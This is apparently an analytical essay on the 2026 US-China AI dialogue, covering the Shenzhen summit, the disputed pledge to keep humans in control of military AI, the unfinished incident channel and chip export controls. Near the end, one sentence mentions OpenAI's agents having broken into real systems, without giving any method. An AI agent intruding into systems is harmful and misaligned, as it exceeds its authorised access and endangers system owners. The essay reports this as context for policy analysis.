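| Name of the dialogue (September) | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
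| Incident channel (September) | For "SI incidents", with no definition | For "AI incidents", with no definition |
| What the dialogue would cover (November) | Testing models before release, human judgement and warnings of incidents | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Military AI (November) | No major military operation without a human involved | AI should remain under human control; no mention of military limits |

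The trade talks were the setting for the AI dialogue, but it is less clear that either side used the dialogue as a bargaining chip. China's commerce ministry, in a statement reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), mentioned the dialogue straight after tariff cuts and new councils on trade and investment. Each side was to cut tariffs on about $30 billion of the other's goods. If China had agreed to AI talks in exchange for lower tariffs, one would expect the American cuts to have been larger than China's. Alarm about the technology seems to have put AI on the agenda, and better trade relations made the talks possible.

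### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. In a speech nine days earlier, Bessent had said he expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bucknall and colleagues had rated such evaluations among the harder subjects for rivals to share. But officials could reasonably start by describing in general terms how they test a model, without revealing the tests themselves.

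Other American actions that month were less cooperative. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres. By then the United States had signed a declaration on AI with nine other countries. Asked about the declaration, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman said nobody should form closed and exclusive circles in AI, as Yicai's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理* (2026) reports.

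The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed on a limit to military AI: "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". If both governments meant this, the limit would go well beyond the nuclear promise of 2024, because armies already use AI in ordinary operations and have much to gain from letting it act faster.

There is reason to doubt that they did. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the meeting. China's state news agency reported only that Xi had told Trump the two countries should prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). That wording is general enough to cover civilian AI such as chatbots.

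Bessent's version also leaves open the hardest question, which Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* raises, of whether a commander's approval of a whole operation is enough or someone must confirm each strike. Suppose a general orders an attack on an island at dawn, and by noon a drone swarm has chosen and destroyed 400 targets by itself. The general has followed the rule as Bessent stated it, because a human launched the operation. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

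An American law could make the promise more believable. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June meant to preserve human accountability in military decisions, but that Congress has not passed them. In September Pete Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would set up an Autonomous Warfare Command. Such a command could still require human approval, but Chinese planners will probably pay more attention to it than to a television interview.

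On 20 November Trump said more than Bessent had, telling reporters that AI might be "too super" and that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails". He gave no details about the guardrails or when officials would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He said he wanted "moderate regulations" but would not accept rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value", and repeated that whoever won in AI would win.

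Even so, this was a real change from September, when he had been reluctant to add any guardrails. Bargaining is an unlikely cause, since his government had made it harder for China to get chips that same week. Domestic problems are a more likely cause, as KJZZ reports that he was under pressure over a series of technology outages in the United States, which had led him to replace the White House's cyber director.

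Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution offered another explanation, telling The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in the American lead gave him more freedom to approve talks on AI. If Chan is right, exaggerating how close China is to catching up makes cooperation harder, as the Cambridge critics would expect. But advocates of racing could also cite his explanation, because they have always said that America should negotiate while it is ahead.

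### The November round

UDN reports that the two sides had also confirmed a second round of the dialogue itself for 27 November, and that their teams had been working out the agenda and the list of participants. It is unclear whether the round took place. Three days before that date, Gilad Abiri proposed in a Caixin commentary, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), that the dialogue take up what developers must do before they release a system.

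Preparation for the incident channel had not gone far by mid-November. Public statements still did not reveal who would staff it, what would count as an incident or what either side should do after receiving a warning, according to EconoTimes. Without these details, the channel could still be useful in an emergency, but officials would have to decide under pressure whether to use it.

Trade talks moved faster than AI talks. Trump and Xi agreed in May to create a Board of Trade, during the same visit on which they agreed to talk about AI. The board began work in late September, and its agriculture group held its first meeting in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, according to News' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). Trade officials have an easier job, because the goods are well defined and customs officers can count shipments. Still, the difference in pace suggests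 that the two governments thought trade was more urgent, or at least knew better how to handle it.

### Whether the talks serve Beijing

Truss's objection has returned in different forms since 2023. A critic can argue that the talks make China look responsible, let it complain about export controls and help it learn from the United States, which is ahead. The Geneva talks support the second point, since China did use them to complain. Sharing methods for testing models would also help Chinese companies more than American ones, because many Chinese companies expect to borrow American work on safety.

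The record up to November 2026 does not show that China gained much from the talks. If Chinese officials hoped to exchange talks on AI for chips, they had not succeeded by then. Washington tightened its chip controls soon after the Lima statement and again three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent said on 20 November that China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips, still the most advanced it could buy, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

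American critics have a better case if they argue that the talks could create false confidence. China has published no promise to keep humans in charge of its weapons, so a president who believes it has agreed to do so might worry less about Chinese drones than he should. The remedy is for both governments to publish the same text of the agreement, as they did with the nuclear statement.

A Chinese critic could make a similar complaint about the Americans. In the interview where he announced the military understanding, Bessent called Chinese models dangerous and said "any SI-based attack that you see" came from them. But OpenAI's agents had broken into real systems only a few months earlier. If the official leading the American side of the dialogue assumes every attack comes from China, Chinese officials have less reason to expect him to believe them when they report an accident.

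Trump and Xi expected to meet for a fourth time that year in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
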